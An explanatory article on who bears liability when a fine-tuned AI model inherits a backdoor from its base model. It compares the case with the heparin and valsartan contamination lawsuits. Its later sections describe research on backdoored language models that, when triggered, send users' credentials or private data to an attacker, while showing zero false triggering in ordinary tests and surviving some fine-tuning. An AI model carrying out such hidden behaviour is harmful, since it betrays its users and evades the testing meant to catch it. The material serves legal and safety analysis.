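# Who Is Responsible When a Fine-Tuned AI Model Inherits a Backdoor

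## Base models, fine-tuning and backdoors

An inherited backdoor is a hidden harmful behaviour that an AI model gets from the model it was built on. Most companies that sell AI products don't train a model from scratch. They adapt a base model, which is a general model that another firm has trained at large cost. If the base model has a hidden fault, the adapted one may have it too, and the company selling it may not know. If someone is harmed as a result, it is unclear who owed that person a duty of care and who should pay.

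The drug industry has an older version of this problem. A firm that sells a finished drug often buys the active ingredient, the substance with the medical effect, from another firm. Contaminated ingredients have reached patients this way at least twice, in the blood thinner heparin in 2007 and 2008 and in the blood-pressure drug valsartan, which regulators began to recall in 2018. Regulators and courts then had to decide which firms in the supply chain to hold responsible.

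### Weights, fine-tuning and triggers

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) defines weights as the learned parameters that determine how a model processes information. Training sets their values. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Some developers also publish their code and training data, but many do not, so firms that build on their models have all the weights without knowing what data the models learned from. Even with the weights, nobody can yet find a hidden instruction by reading them, as a programmer can by reading source code line by line.

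Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of an existing model by training it further, usually on far less data than the original training used. A firm that fine-tunes a base model on medical notes keeps nearly everything the model could already do, which is the commercial attraction, but it cannot choose to keep only the good parts.

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) defines a backdoor as hidden behaviour that produces malicious outputs when a particular input pattern, the trigger, appears. In its experiments on models that write software, the trigger was a comment in code, and the hidden behaviour was a command that sends a file of the user's credentials to an attacker. The researchers measured the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs with the trigger that set off the hidden behaviour, and the false triggering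 rate, which is the same share for inputs without the trigger. On 100 inputs without the trigger, the false triggering rate was zero at every step they checked in the last stage of training, so a buyer trying such a model on ordinary work would have noticed nothing. Further training on harmless data weakened the backdoor in these experiments but did not remove it.

People use the word "backdoor" loosely. According to a think-tank brief, FDD's *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), the security firm CrowdStrike found signs that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek write flawed code more readily when the request mentions subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. This behavior looks like a backdoor, but that doesn't mean anyone planted it, since a model can pick up a strange association from its training by accident.

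By April 2025, researchers at the security firm Protect AI had found over 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, according to an article in War on the Rocks. Scanners that find such files mostly look for code that someone has bundled with a model and that runs when a user loads it. They will miss a true backdoor because it is in the model's weights.

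### The chain from developer to patient

Suppose company A, the base developer, trains a base model and releases the weights. H runs a model hub, a website that stores models for anyone to download. Company B, the fine-tuner, downloads A's model from H, trains it further on medical text, and sells the result as an assistant that reads patient records and proposes doses. Clinic C, the deployer, uses the assistant in its daily work. A patient's record contains a rare phrase that is the trigger for a backdoor in the model, and the assistant proposes a wrong dose. A nurse gives the dose, and it injures the patient. Neither B nor C put the backdoor there or knew about it.

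Some invented numbers show how such a fault can stay out of sight. Let the phrase occur in one record in 100,000. If B tries the assistant on 1,000 ordinary records before selling it, the chance of meeting the phrase even once is about 1%. Clinic C, with 200 records a day, would expect to meet it once in 500 days. But if B sells to 500 clinics of that size, the phrase comes up about once a day somewhere. Even if fine-tuning has weakened the backdoor so far that it fires on only one triggered record in five, that still makes a wrong dose every five days. (An attacker who can get the phrase into records on purpose doesn't have to wait for chance.)

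Chains like this are now common. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes software for writing code, launched a coding model called Composer 2. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names the base model as Kimi K2.5, a 1.04-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI. Cursor chose it based on internal tests of coding knowledge and related abilities, and on how well it would run in service. Cursor then trained it further on a large body of data, mostly code, and after that by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and its weights are adjusted based on the score for each attempt.

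Cursor confirmed the origin after users spotted references to Kimi and pressed for an explanation, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, said that only about a quarter of the computing work behind the final model came from the base. Moonshot said in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced that Cursor used Kimi through the hosted platform of another company, Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership. Moonshot thus corresponds roughly to A, Cursor to B and Fireworks, in part, to H. The later Composer 2.5 has the same base (*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*), so a single fault in Kimi K2.5 could have reached both products. There is no public evidence of such a fault.

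On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two committees of the US House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, released a report on American firms that build on Chinese open-weight models. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the report's main examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's owner, Anysphere, and it attributes the trend to the models' low price, ease of customisation and good performance.

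Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families and thought replacing one particular model could take six months.

In their foreword to the House Homeland Security Committee's report (2026), the chairmen point out that a firm can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing where it came from. They are arguing against dependence on China and chose their examples accordingly, but their account of how models spread would apply to a base model from anywhere. Alibaba's Qwen models had over 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face alone by March 2026, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review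 Commission.

IANS reported that Airbnb and DoorDash both told the committees they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese model developer and had not paid any of them. A fine-tuner in that position has at most a licence, and open licences usually disclaim every warranty. The patient in the example has no contract with A and probably none with B. Contract law therefore does little to determine who is responsible. That depends mainly on tort law, which covers civil wrongs even between people who have no agreement, and on statutes on defective products.

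### Four ways in

There are four ways the backdoor could have got into the model that B downloaded, and they differ in who could have stopped it.

A may have planted the backdoor on purpose. In that case, only A could have prevented it, and B and C could at most have looked for it or chosen another supplier. Blame is easy to assign here, but collecting damages may be hard if A is in a country whose courts will not enforce a foreign judgment.

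An employee of A may have planted the backdoor against the company's wishes. A is still the party that could have prevented it, because A decides who has access to the training run, whether a second person reviews each change, and what records are kept. But the employee's role affects whether A is at fault. A court would have to decide whether A supervised its staff properly and, if it did, whether an employer is still liable for an employee's sabotage.

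Or an outsider may have planted material in the data that A gathered. Developers take much of their training text from public web pages that they do not control. A could have chosen its sources more narrowly or filtered them harder, but no filter over that much text will catch everything, so whether A "could have prevented" the backdoor is a matter of degree. The people who run the pages might also have caught the planted material. B had no say in any of this and often cannot see the data even afterwards.

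Finally, A's release may be clean, but someone else may have uploaded an altered copy to H under A's name or a very similar one. A could have done little beyond publishing a fingerprint of the genuine file, a short code computed from the file's contents that no longer matches if anyone changes them. H could have checked who the uploader was. B could have compared the fingerprint of its download with the one A published. This comparison takes minutes and is probably the easiest precaution anywhere in the chain, but it can't detect a backdoor that got in before A released the model, because the genuine file would already contain it.

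All of this looks the same to the patient, and it may look the same to B. This makes simple rules hard to apply fairly. Making A pay whenever a model bearing its name does harm would hold it liable for strangers' forgeries, while making only the person who planted the backdoor pay would often leave the patient with a claim against someone nobody can find.

### The law that applies

No court in the United States or Europe appears to have ruled on an inherited backdoor, so lawyers in the first case will have to rely on more general law.

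In the United States that is mostly state law, which varies from state to state. An injured person can usually plead both strict liability, which is liability for harm from a defective product without proof that the maker was careless, and negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. If the patient sues B in strict liability, the patient must show that the assistant was defective and that the defect caused the injury, and B's thorough testing is generally no defense. In a negligence claim, the argument is mostly about B's testing. American courts have not agreed on whether software is a "product" for the purposes of strict liability. A will also want to call itself a component supplier, a party whose material or part ends up inside someone else's finished product, because American law often treats such parties more leniently.

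The European Union has had strict liability for defective products since a 1985 directive. In 2024, the EU adopted a revised Product Liability Directive, which replaces the earlier one and expressly covers software, including AI systems. It also makes more people potentially liable, including "any person who substantially modifies a product outside of the manufacturer's control", as quoted in Mondaq's *Will the EU's New Product Liability Directive Result in an Expanded Definition*. A substantial modification is a change so large that the law treats whoever made it as a new manufacturer, which may well include B.

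According to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the new rules cover products that reach the market on or after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, so different rules could apply within a single supply chain. If A released its weights in 2025 and B launches its assistant in 2027, the new directive covers the assistant, but A can argue that the old one governs its part. Lawyers disputed for years whether software counted as a product under the old directive.

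A directive takes effect through national statutes, and many of these are late. In the late summer of 2026, Reed Smith counted three member states with finished laws (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with drafts. Of the other twelve, five had made no publicly known progress. Germany's parliament has since passed an act, in October, that applies from 9 December and exempts open-source software developed or supplied outside business activity (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). If a state misses the deadline, a patient there generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company, although its judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can.

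Under the directive, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Member states have some freedom to depart from this rule, so even laws passed on time will differ. According to Reed Smith, Germany is keeping the defence for most products, while Finland will continue to exclude it. A patient harmed by an undetectable backdoor might therefore have a claim in Finland but not in Germany.

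The EU AI Act requires those who supply AI models and systems to document them, test them and manage their risks, and public authorities enforce these duties with fines. It gives an injured patient no right to compensation. The duties on providers of general-purpose models, which is what A's base model would normally be, began to apply in August 2025. Those on high-risk systems, which may include B's medical assistant, apply later. A fine-tuner that does enough further training can also become the provider of a general-purpose model, with duties of its own. A breach of the Act may still help the patient indirectly, because compliance with mandatory safety requirements helps determine whether a product is defective under the Product Liability Directive.

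## How contaminated heparin and valsartan reached patients

Someone in China mixed a cheap imitation into the raw material for heparin. An ingredient maker for valsartan accidentally created a probable carcinogen when it changed its production process. In both cases, patients sued the companies that sold the finished drugs, even though those companies had not caused the contamination.

### From pig intestines to Baxter

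Patients receive heparin before heart surgery and dialysis. Manufacturers extract it from animal tissue, almost always the lining of pig intestines, and China is essential to the trade because of its large pig herds.

The Pew Charitable Trusts, an American policy organisation, described each step in the heparin supply chain. Slaughterhouses supplied intestines to small workshops, which stripped out the mucous membrane and extracted crude heparin from it. The workshops sold this to refiners, sometimes through dealers called consolidators. Changzhou SPL, a plant in eastern China, refined the crude heparin into the active ingredient. The plant's owner, Scientific Protein Laboratories of Wisconsin, supplied the ingredient to Baxter Healthcare, which put the drug into vials. Baxter produced roughly half of the American supply, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *Lessons from Heparin*.

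Baxter's heparin had been made from Chinese crude heparin since 1996, and Changzhou SPL joined the supply chain in 2004. Each party could believe that someone else had checked the Changzhou plant. Baxter relied on another company's earlier assessment until it audited the plant itself in 2007. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the plant as a supplier without inspecting it, partly because its staff confused the plant with another site in a database. China classed the plant as a chemical factory, so it was not registered with the drug regulator and probably had no official oversight there either.

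Nobody was monitoring the earlier links in the supply chain. Outsourcing-Pharma's *No inspections of heparin sites in China in 20 months pre-crisis* (2010) reported that the FDA had concentrated on plants that make active ingredients, not on producers of crude heparin. During and after the crisis, FDA inspectors made 14 visits to 11 Chinese heparin firms. Baxter tried to examine its supply chain in 2008, but the workshops and consolidators refused to let its investigators in. Two consolidators also turned the FDA away.

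The motive was probably money. A virus had killed many of China's pigs, and the cost of heparin more than doubled between May and November 2007. Someone began to stretch the supply with oversulfated chondroitin sulfate (OSCS), a chemically altered form of a common dietary supplement. OSCS cost about a hundredth as much to make as heparin. An industry insider cited by Pew estimated that the sellers used one to three tons of it and made $1 million to $3 million in profit.

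### How the imitation passed the tests

Heparin is hard to test because it is a mixture that varies from batch to batch. Its molecules are chains of sugar units that differ in length, and the basic two-sugar unit has 32 possible versions. Manufacturers therefore judged a batch largely by how strongly it slowed clotting compared with a reference sample. OSCS also slows clotting, so a batch diluted with it could still look like heparin of the right strength. The other official tests of the time were too coarse to tell two such similar substances apart.

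The FDA found that oversulfated chondroitin sulfate (OSCS) made up between 2% and 50% of the contaminated heparin samples it tested. Several contaminated lots had passed the standard checks, which suggested to Pharma Manufacturing that whoever was responsible understood the limits of those checks very well. This is an inference, since nobody has ever questioned the people who did it, but it is a strong one. OSCS does not occur in nature, so someone had to make it on purpose. Ordinary chondroitin sulfate would have been an easier filler, but it has almost no effect on clotting, so the heparin would have tested as weaker.

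FDA chemists made the first progress using capillary electrophoresis, which separates molecules by how fast they move through a thin tube in an electric field, and enzymes that break heparin down. Both methods indicated that the samples contained something other than heparin. The agency then asked Ram Sasisekharan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to identify it. His group took ten samples, six contaminated and four clean, and hid which were which before sending them for analysis. A laboratory in Milan and another at Momenta Pharmaceuticals joined the work.

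The decisive technique was nuclear magnetic resonance, which places a sample in a strong magnetic field and records a signal from each chemical group at its own position on a scale. One group in heparin gives a peak at 2.06, and a common impurity, dermatan sulfate, gives one at 2.08. The analysts found another peak at 2.16 that neither substance produces. They then used more elaborate measurements to work out the full structure of the substance responsible, including an arrangement of sulfate groups that nobody had seen in normal heparin.

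Researchers still had to show that this substance made people ill. They gave it to pigs, which developed the same symptoms as the patients. Rodents apparently do not react to it, so a routine screen on rats or mice would not have revealed the danger. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, laboratory tests showed that the contaminated heparin strongly activated an enzyme that can release bradykinin, which acts powerfully on blood vessels. This fits the sudden falls in blood pressure that doctors had reported.

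The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the FDA's handling of the crisis in *Response to Heparin Contamination Helped Protect Public Health* (2010). In early March 2008, according to the report, the FDA published tests that could detect contaminated heparin, and it identified the contaminant in the middle of that month. Chemists could tell contaminated heparin from clean heparin before they knew exactly what the contaminant was because they had clean samples for comparison.

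### The outbreak and the number of deaths

In early January 2008 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the FDA began to receive reports of severe allergic reactions in dialysis patients. Within about two days the CDC suspected Baxter's heparin and told the FDA, and the two agencies confirmed the link about three weeks later. By the end of January the FDA knew that the active ingredient came from China. Baxter recalled nine lots that month and the rest in February.

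The main investigation, which Blossom and colleagues reported in *Outbreak of Adverse Reactions Associated with Contaminated Heparin* (2008), was a case-control study comparing 21 dialysis facilities where patients had reactions with 23 where they did not. All of the facilities with reactions used Baxter heparin, compared with one of the 23 without (4.3%). The investigators identified 152 reactions in 113 patients from 13 states between 19 November 2007 and 31 January 2008. Patients often had shortness of breath, nausea or a drop in blood pressure within half an hour of a dose.

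The researchers also looked beyond the brand to individual lots. For 130 reactions, they knew which lots the facility had in stock, and in 128 of these the stock included contaminated heparin. For 54 reactions, they knew which lot the patient had received, and 52 of these followed a contaminated dose. Few investigations of a defective product produce evidence this clear. The evidence concerns allergic reactions, though, and deaths were much harder to explain.

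The most frequently cited figure for deaths linked to contaminated heparin is 81, which NEJM Clinician attributes to the CDC as of April 2008. *Baxter pays $625K in first heparin contamination suit*, in Cardiovascular Business, gives the same figure, along with 785 severe allergic reactions. Jawed Fareed, a heparin researcher at Loyola University, told Pharma Manufacturing that the FDA had attributed only 3 of 83 reported deaths to the contaminant and had not published evidence that others could check. GAO reviewed 94 death reports from the FDA's analyses and concluded that the FDA could not firmly link any of them to contaminated heparin. BioSpace also cites 11 reported deaths involving medical devices that contain heparin.

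These figures differ partly because they cover different periods and products. A larger problem is that most of them count reports of patients who died after receiving heparin, whether or not the drug caused the death. Patients who need dialysis or heart surgery are often gravely ill already, and many of the files lacked the information needed to separate the drug's effect from the course of the disease. The real number may be well below 81. It could also be higher, since doctors who suspected nothing in late 2007 would have had no reason to file a report.

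Investigators never found out who was responsible. They detected OSCS in the active ingredient made at Changzhou and in the crude that consolidators had delivered to the plant, so the adulteration happened before the crude arrived there. At a congressional hearing in April 2008, Baxter called its product the target of a "deliberate adulteration scheme", according to BioCentury's *Baxter says heparin contamination 'deliberate'*. Scientific Protein Laboratories told the committee that someone had put a synthetic contaminant into China's supply of crude. Both companies had an obvious interest in blaming suppliers, but the samples of crude support their account. Chinese regulators denied that OSCS had caused the reactions.

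The FDA could not trace the original source. Members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee were still pressing the agency for its documents three years after the outbreak, Fierce Pharma reported in *Three Years After U.S. Deaths and Serious Complications*.

### A change of solvent

Generic manufacturers took over much of the valsartan market after the patent on Diovan, the original brand, expired. Most of them bought the active ingredient or made it at plants in Asia. Zhejiang Huahai, a Chinese company, was one of the main makers of the ingredient.

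The valsartan contamination began with an ordinary production decision. By 2012 Zhejiang Huahai had adopted a new process with different solvents, according to Tavrn's *Valsartan Lawsuit* (2026), a review of the litigation by a legal-software company. One solvent could break down into dimethylamine, and a later step used nitrite to destroy a leftover reagent. Under the right conditions, dimethylamine and nitrite react to form N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA), which regulators class as a probable human carcinogen.

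A chemist who had considered how these substances might react together could probably have predicted the result. The FDA later faulted Zhejiang Huahai in a warning letter for failing to evaluate whether impurities that damage DNA could form. The companies that bought the ingredient tested it against the accepted standards, which did not include a test for NDMA because nobody expected to find any. Teva and Torrent, two of the firms that made the finished pills, told the court that they had complied with those standards and with good manufacturing practice rules.

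On 6 June 2018, a customer complained to Zhejiang Huahai about an unexplained peak when its valsartan was tested for leftover solvents. The peak turned out to be a contaminant, NDMA. On 13 July the FDA announced the first American recalls, and regulators in Europe and Canada acted at about the same time. Chemists later found a related compound, NDEA, in some valsartan, and in March 2019 they found a third in the family of blood-pressure drugs that includes valsartan.

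The FDA considers up to 96 nanograms of NDMA a day acceptable. Its tests after the recalls found between 15,180 and 16,300 nanograms, 158 to 170 times that limit, according to *MTD Opinion 5* (Kugler, 2021), a ruling by the federal judge then in charge of the American lawsuits.

For a single patient, however, the added risk was small. The limit is meant to allow about one extra cancer among 100,000 people who take in that much every day for 70 years. If risk rises in proportion to the total dose, the usual cautious assumption, six years of pills at 165 times the limit would cause about 14 extra cancers per 100,000 people, or one in 7,000. This is a serious harm across millions of patients, but any one patient who develops cancer probably did so for another reason.

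The longest estimate of how long contaminated valsartan reached patients is six years, which Kugler calculated by counting from the earliest manufacturing changes, in 2012, to the recalls. Tavrn cites an FDA estimate of up to four years. Either way, the drug reached a great many people, because almost all the generic valsartan sold in the United States came from the manufacturers in the lawsuit.

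How early Zhejiang Huahai noticed the problem is still in dispute. In 2021 the court ordered the company to produce its president for questioning and to hand over documents it wanted to withhold under China's state secrets law. The president did not appear. In 2024 a court-appointed official imposed sanctions that would allow a jury to draw conclusions about what the company knew and whether it tried to prevent disclosure, according to Law360's *Valsartan Losartan and Irbesartan Products Liability Litigation*. Zhejiang Huahai has called the sanctions too harsh. No one suggests that the company wanted NDMA in its product, but a maker may learn of an accidental contaminant before the recall.

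### The four kinds of defendant

By early 2021 there were about 40 defendants. Kugler sorted them into manufacturers, wholesalers and pharmacies, then divided the manufacturers by whether they made the ingredient or the finished pill.

| Place in the chain | Examples among the defendants | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Ingredient makers | Zhejiang Huahai, Hetero, Aurobindo, Mylan | Made the active ingredient, valsartan |
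| Finished-dose makers | Teva, Torrent | Turned the ingredient into pills and sold them under their own names |
| Wholesalers | AmerisourceBergen, Cardinal Health, McKesson | Bought pills in bulk and resold them |
| Pharmacies | Walgreens, Walmart, Kroger, CVS | Supplied pills to patients |

The groups overlap somewhat. Mylan, for example, made both the ingredient and finished pills. The division still matters because each group made its own arguments for dismissing the claims against it, and wholesalers and pharmacies had some success.

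In the example of the clinic's dosing assistant, A corresponds to the ingredient maker and B to the finished-dose maker. The hub, H, is closest to a wholesaler. Clinic C has no exact equivalent in the table, but it resembles the dialysis facilities that gave patients Baxter's heparin.

### What patients recovered

In 2011 a court in Cook County, Illinois, awarded $625,000 to the estate of Steven Johansen, a 63-year-old Chicago man who died after receiving contaminated heparin during dialysis. The award, for what he suffered over five days, was the first to come from hundreds of heparin lawsuits. The judge held that the drug was "defective as a matter of law".

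That holding meant the case did not depend on who had adulterated the crude heparin. Baxter had not done it and said it was the victim of a fraud, but it had sold a vial that contained something other than heparin. Baxter staff had called this heparin "the cheap stuff" in internal documents, according to a law firm's press release quoted in Cardiovascular Business, but the estate did not need such evidence once the judge had found a defect. Other heparin suits were still pending in Chicago and Toledo after the award.

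The valsartan litigation has been larger and slower. In February 2019 a judicial panel sent the federal cases to a single court in New Jersey so that one judge could manage the questions they had in common. Some plaintiffs say the pills gave them cancer. Others, including insurers, want back some of the money they spent on a contaminated product, and a third group wants the defendants to pay for medical checks in case its members fall ill later. In 2023 the court allowed the claims for repayment and for medical checks to go forward as class actions. In 2025 it ruled that the pills could not be treated as worthless, so buyers have no automatic right to a full refund.

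No jury had reached a verdict by June 2026. The first injury case ended in November 2025 without a trial, after the judge excluded the plaintiff's medical expert on causation. Four more test cases, all against Zhejiang Huahai, are in preparation, and 1,424 actions were pending on 1 May 2026. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Pending MDL Dockets By MDL Number* (2026) listed the litigation as still open on 1 July.

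The largest of three proposed settlements over wasted spending is with Hetero, an Indian company that made both the ingredient and the pills. Under the terms in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey's *Consumer Economic Loss Class Action Settlement Notice* (2026), Hetero will pay $11,365,489.80. Lawyers' fees come out first, then consumers can share up to 40% of what is left, and insurers and other payers receive the remainder. A patient without detailed receipts can get at most $40 for each month's supply and $120 altogether, since the settlement covers only pills sold from May to July 2018. Hetero denies wrongdoing, and the agreement does not affect injury claims.

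The other two settlements concern related drugs with similar impurities. Vivimed agreed to pay $1,899,000 over losartan (Mealey's, *Drug Manufacturer Agrees To $1.89M Settlement To End Claims In Losartan MDL*, 2025), and Aurobindo agreed to pay $2 million over irbesartan. The three settlements total about $15.3 million. The court gave them preliminary approval on 2 February 2026 and scheduled a final approval hearing for 30 June.

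Aurobindo's agreement is unusually broad. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Approval* (2026), it also covers buyers' claims for economic loss against every manufacturer, wholesaler and pharmacy further down the supply chain that dealt in the affected irbesartan. The ingredient maker is in effect paying to protect its customers. A separate settlement covers injury claims over the drug. As of June 2026, there was no settlement with Zhejiang Huahai, Teva or Torrent.

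### Deliberate and accidental contamination

The important difference between the two cases is why the tests missed the contaminant. Whoever put OSCS into heparin chose a substance that gave the right result on the official test, so repeating that test would not have exposed it. The NDMA in valsartan was not designed to escape detection and got through because nobody was looking for it. It became known within weeks of a customer running a test that happened to detect it.

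A planted backdoor is like the heparin imitation in this respect. Zhan and colleagues measured a false-trigger rate of zero, so a backdoored model tested without the trigger would pass, as contaminated lots of heparin did. If nobody intended the flawed code that CrowdStrike found in DeepSeek's models, it is more like the valsartan contamination. A buyer who tests widely has a fair chance of finding such a fault, because nobody designed it to escape the tests.

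The two cases also differed in who could be held responsible. The people who adulterated the heparin could not be traced because workshops and dealers refused access, and a rule that made only the wrongdoer pay would have given Johansen's estate nothing. Zhejiang Huahai is a known company with production records, though the valsartan plaintiffs had to fight for years to see them. The company had made the change to the manufacturing process and was best placed to ask what that change might do.

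A base developer that changes its training methods and produces a harmful association it never checked for is in much the same position as Zhejiang Huahai. A developer that gathers text from millions of web pages, a few of which a stranger has planted something in, is closer to Changzhou SPL, which bought crude heparin from dealers and refined it. Changzhou SPL was a victim of the fraud, but it was not blameless, since FDA inspectors who visited after the outbreak found that its controls on incoming raw materials were inadequate.

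The heparin and valsartan cases differ from a backdoored model in two ways. A chemist who knew what to look for could measure OSCS or NDMA in any contaminated sample. A backdoor is present in every copy of the weights, but a tester who knows it exists may still find no sign of it without the trigger. The contaminants also remained in the drugs that reached patients, whereas a fine-tuner changes the weights before selling the model and may unknowingly weaken or remove the backdoor.

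## Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning

An active ingredient usually passes into the tablet chemically unchanged, and so does a contaminant. Company B, however, changes the model's weights, which gives company A an argument the ingredient maker did not have. A manufacturer is generally responsible for defects that were in its product when it released it, but not for defects someone else added later. If the clinic's assistant proposes a wrong dose, A can say that this is not the model it released. The strength of that argument depends on what happens to a backdoor when an honest firm trains the model further on clean data.

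Researchers have studied this question since at least 2024, when Hubinger and colleagues found in *Sleeper Agents* that backdoors could persist through the training developers use to make a model safe. Later experiments are closer to B's situation because they put a backdoored model through the kind of training a customer would do for its own product.

### Measuring survival

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, write the attack success rate and the false triggering rate as conditional probabilities:

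Attack success rate = P(hidden act | trigger present)

False triggering rate = P(hidden act | trigger absent)

The bar means "given that". A backdoor shows up as a gap between the two rates, so neither rate means much alone. A model that sends out the user's passwords on every input has an attack success rate of 100%, but its false triggering rate is also 100%. That model is broken, and B would notice within minutes. If fine-tuning brought both rates to 20%, the trigger would no longer make any difference, and the product would have a general fault that ordinary testing could find.

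Small samples leave both rates uncertain. When Zhan and colleagues saw no false triggers on 100 clean inputs, the true rate could still have been as high as about 3%. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested about 1,000 requests without the trigger, many times each, and saw the hidden act in at most 0.06% of the replies. They also gave the trigger to models that had never had the backdoor, and those models never did the hidden act. This second check matters for liability because it rules out the trigger causing the hidden act in any model of that kind.

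How often a backdoor appears to work also depends on how many tries each request gets. Hu and colleagues had their largest model, with four billion parameters, answer each request 32 times. With a trigger that occurs naturally in users' requests, the model performed the hidden behavior in 50.9% of single tries, but it did so at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of requests. With a rarer trigger, the figures were 1.8% and 10.5%. If every request had carried the same 1.8% risk on each try, 32 tries would have set off the backdoor for about 44% of requests. The successes must therefore have been concentrated in a smaller share of requests, so a low average can include some requests that trigger the backdoor quite reliably.

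### Heavy fine-tuning removes most of it

Zhan and colleagues reproduced, on a small scale, what a firm like Cursor does. They started with three open coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, each containing the credential-stealing backdoor described earlier. Acting as a developer unaware of the backdoor, they trained each model on 5,000 records of correctly completed programming tasks. They made 3,000 updates to the weights, each after eight examples, so the training went over each record nearly five times. They then used reinforcement learning for 150 steps on a pool of 1,600 tasks, giving the model a full reward for fixing the software and a partial one for a repair that resembled the right answer.

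The researchers tested the models on 100 half-finished tasks, each with and without the trigger. They counted how often a model's next reply issued the malicious command. Replies that only mentioned the command did not count.

| Model size | Attack success at release | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
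| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Supervised fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the reduction in the backdoor's effect. The later changes amounted to one input in a hundred, which is negligible in practice. A backdoor that the researchers had strengthened before release survived far more often at all three model sizes.

The trigger's position also affected the result. The table gives the figures for triggers at random points in the task. When the researchers put the trigger at the first possible place instead, the fine-tuned 3-billion model did the hidden act on none of the 100 inputs, and the 7-billion model on two. Testing only that position would have missed the backdoor in the smallest model, which still did the hidden act on eight inputs in a hundred when the trigger was at random points.

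In the same first-place setting, the 30-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues don't explain the rise, which could easily be chance with only 100 inputs. They had seen a larger rise in a 7-billion-parameter model, from 51% to 70%, which is harder to attribute to chance. That result came from an earlier division of their data, in which some material appeared in more than one set.

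The earlier division of the data also left much more of the backdoor in place after supervised fine-tuning, 40% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% in the 3-billion-parameter one, even though the training procedure was the same. Survival was twice as high in one model and six times as high in the other when the researchers divided their data differently, so the percentages in the table can't be assumed to apply to a commercial product.

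Another 3,100 updates on the same records lowered the rate for the 7-billion-parameter model only from 20% to 17%. A further 3,100 updates on new records then lowered it to 2%. The new records also came from different tasks and showed failed attempts rather than successful ones, so it isn't clear that their novelty caused the larger drop. An honest fine-tuner chooses its data for reasons unrelated to backdoors, but that choice may determine how much of a backdoor remains.

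The 30-billion-parameter model solved 101 of 300 standard programming tasks before it had the backdoor and 20 afterwards. Few companies would build a product on a model that weak, so the backdoor's low survival rate there is little evidence of how often one would survive in a base model that people would want to use.

### Light fine-tuning may remove almost none

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, got nearly the opposite result. They studied agents, models that carry out tasks using software tools or websites, with a backdoor that made them send a user's private information to an outside server. They trained the backdoored agents on clean data, then tested them on two standard sets of tasks. Attack success stayed above 90% on τ-Bench, where the agent serves customers of a shop or an airline, and at 100% on WebArena, where it performs tasks on websites. The agents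 also got better at their ordinary work at first, so a developer watching only that would have thought the training was going well.

The amount of training explains the difference better than model size does. Both teams used Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, though Zhan and colleagues used the coding versions. In the largest τ-Bench run, Boisvert and colleagues trained on 5,000 clean examples twice, using 32 examples per update, for a total of roughly 310 updates. Zhan and colleagues made 3,000. The learning rate, which sets how far each update can move the weights, was also fifty times lower on τ-Bench. Multiplying the number of updates by the learning rate gives a crude measure of how far the weights could move in total, and by that measure the coding models' weights could move nearly 500 times as far.

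The content of the clean data probably also mattered. Boisvert and colleagues tested the agents on airline tasks, but only 70 of their clean examples came from that setting, and the rest were general tool-use exercises. Zhan and colleagues trained and tested on the same kind of programming work, so their clean examples repeatedly showed the model a normal next step in the situations where the trigger would later appear.

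In WebArena, the backdoor still fired every time, which is harder to explain this way. The learning rate was 20% to 40% of the one Zhan and colleagues used, which is not a huge difference. The clean data also came from the same source as the model's earlier training data, which should have made removal more likely.

Some of the gap comes from the scoring. Zhan and colleagues looked at one reply, while Boisvert and colleagues counted a success if the agent did the hidden act at any point in a task. If a backdoor fires on 20% of replies and the trigger stays in view for ten replies, the chance of at least one firing is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%, assuming the replies are independent. A backdoor that looks weakened when scored on one reply could therefore look almost intact when scored on a whole task. The replies are probably not independent, given how the successes clustered in Hu and colleagues'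 experiment, so the real effect would be smaller. It also would not bring the figure on WebArena to exactly 100%, so part of the disagreement remains unexplained.

The two teams do agree that reinforcement learning can leave a backdoor in place. Boisvert and colleagues took a model whose backdoor worked 99.7% of the time when triggered and trained it on 200 clean tasks, rewarding it only for completing them. After three passes, the backdoor still worked 99.6% of the time, while success on ordinary tasks had risen from about 35% to 45%. This is probably because the training tasks contained no trigger, so the model never performed the hidden act during training and never lost a reward for it.

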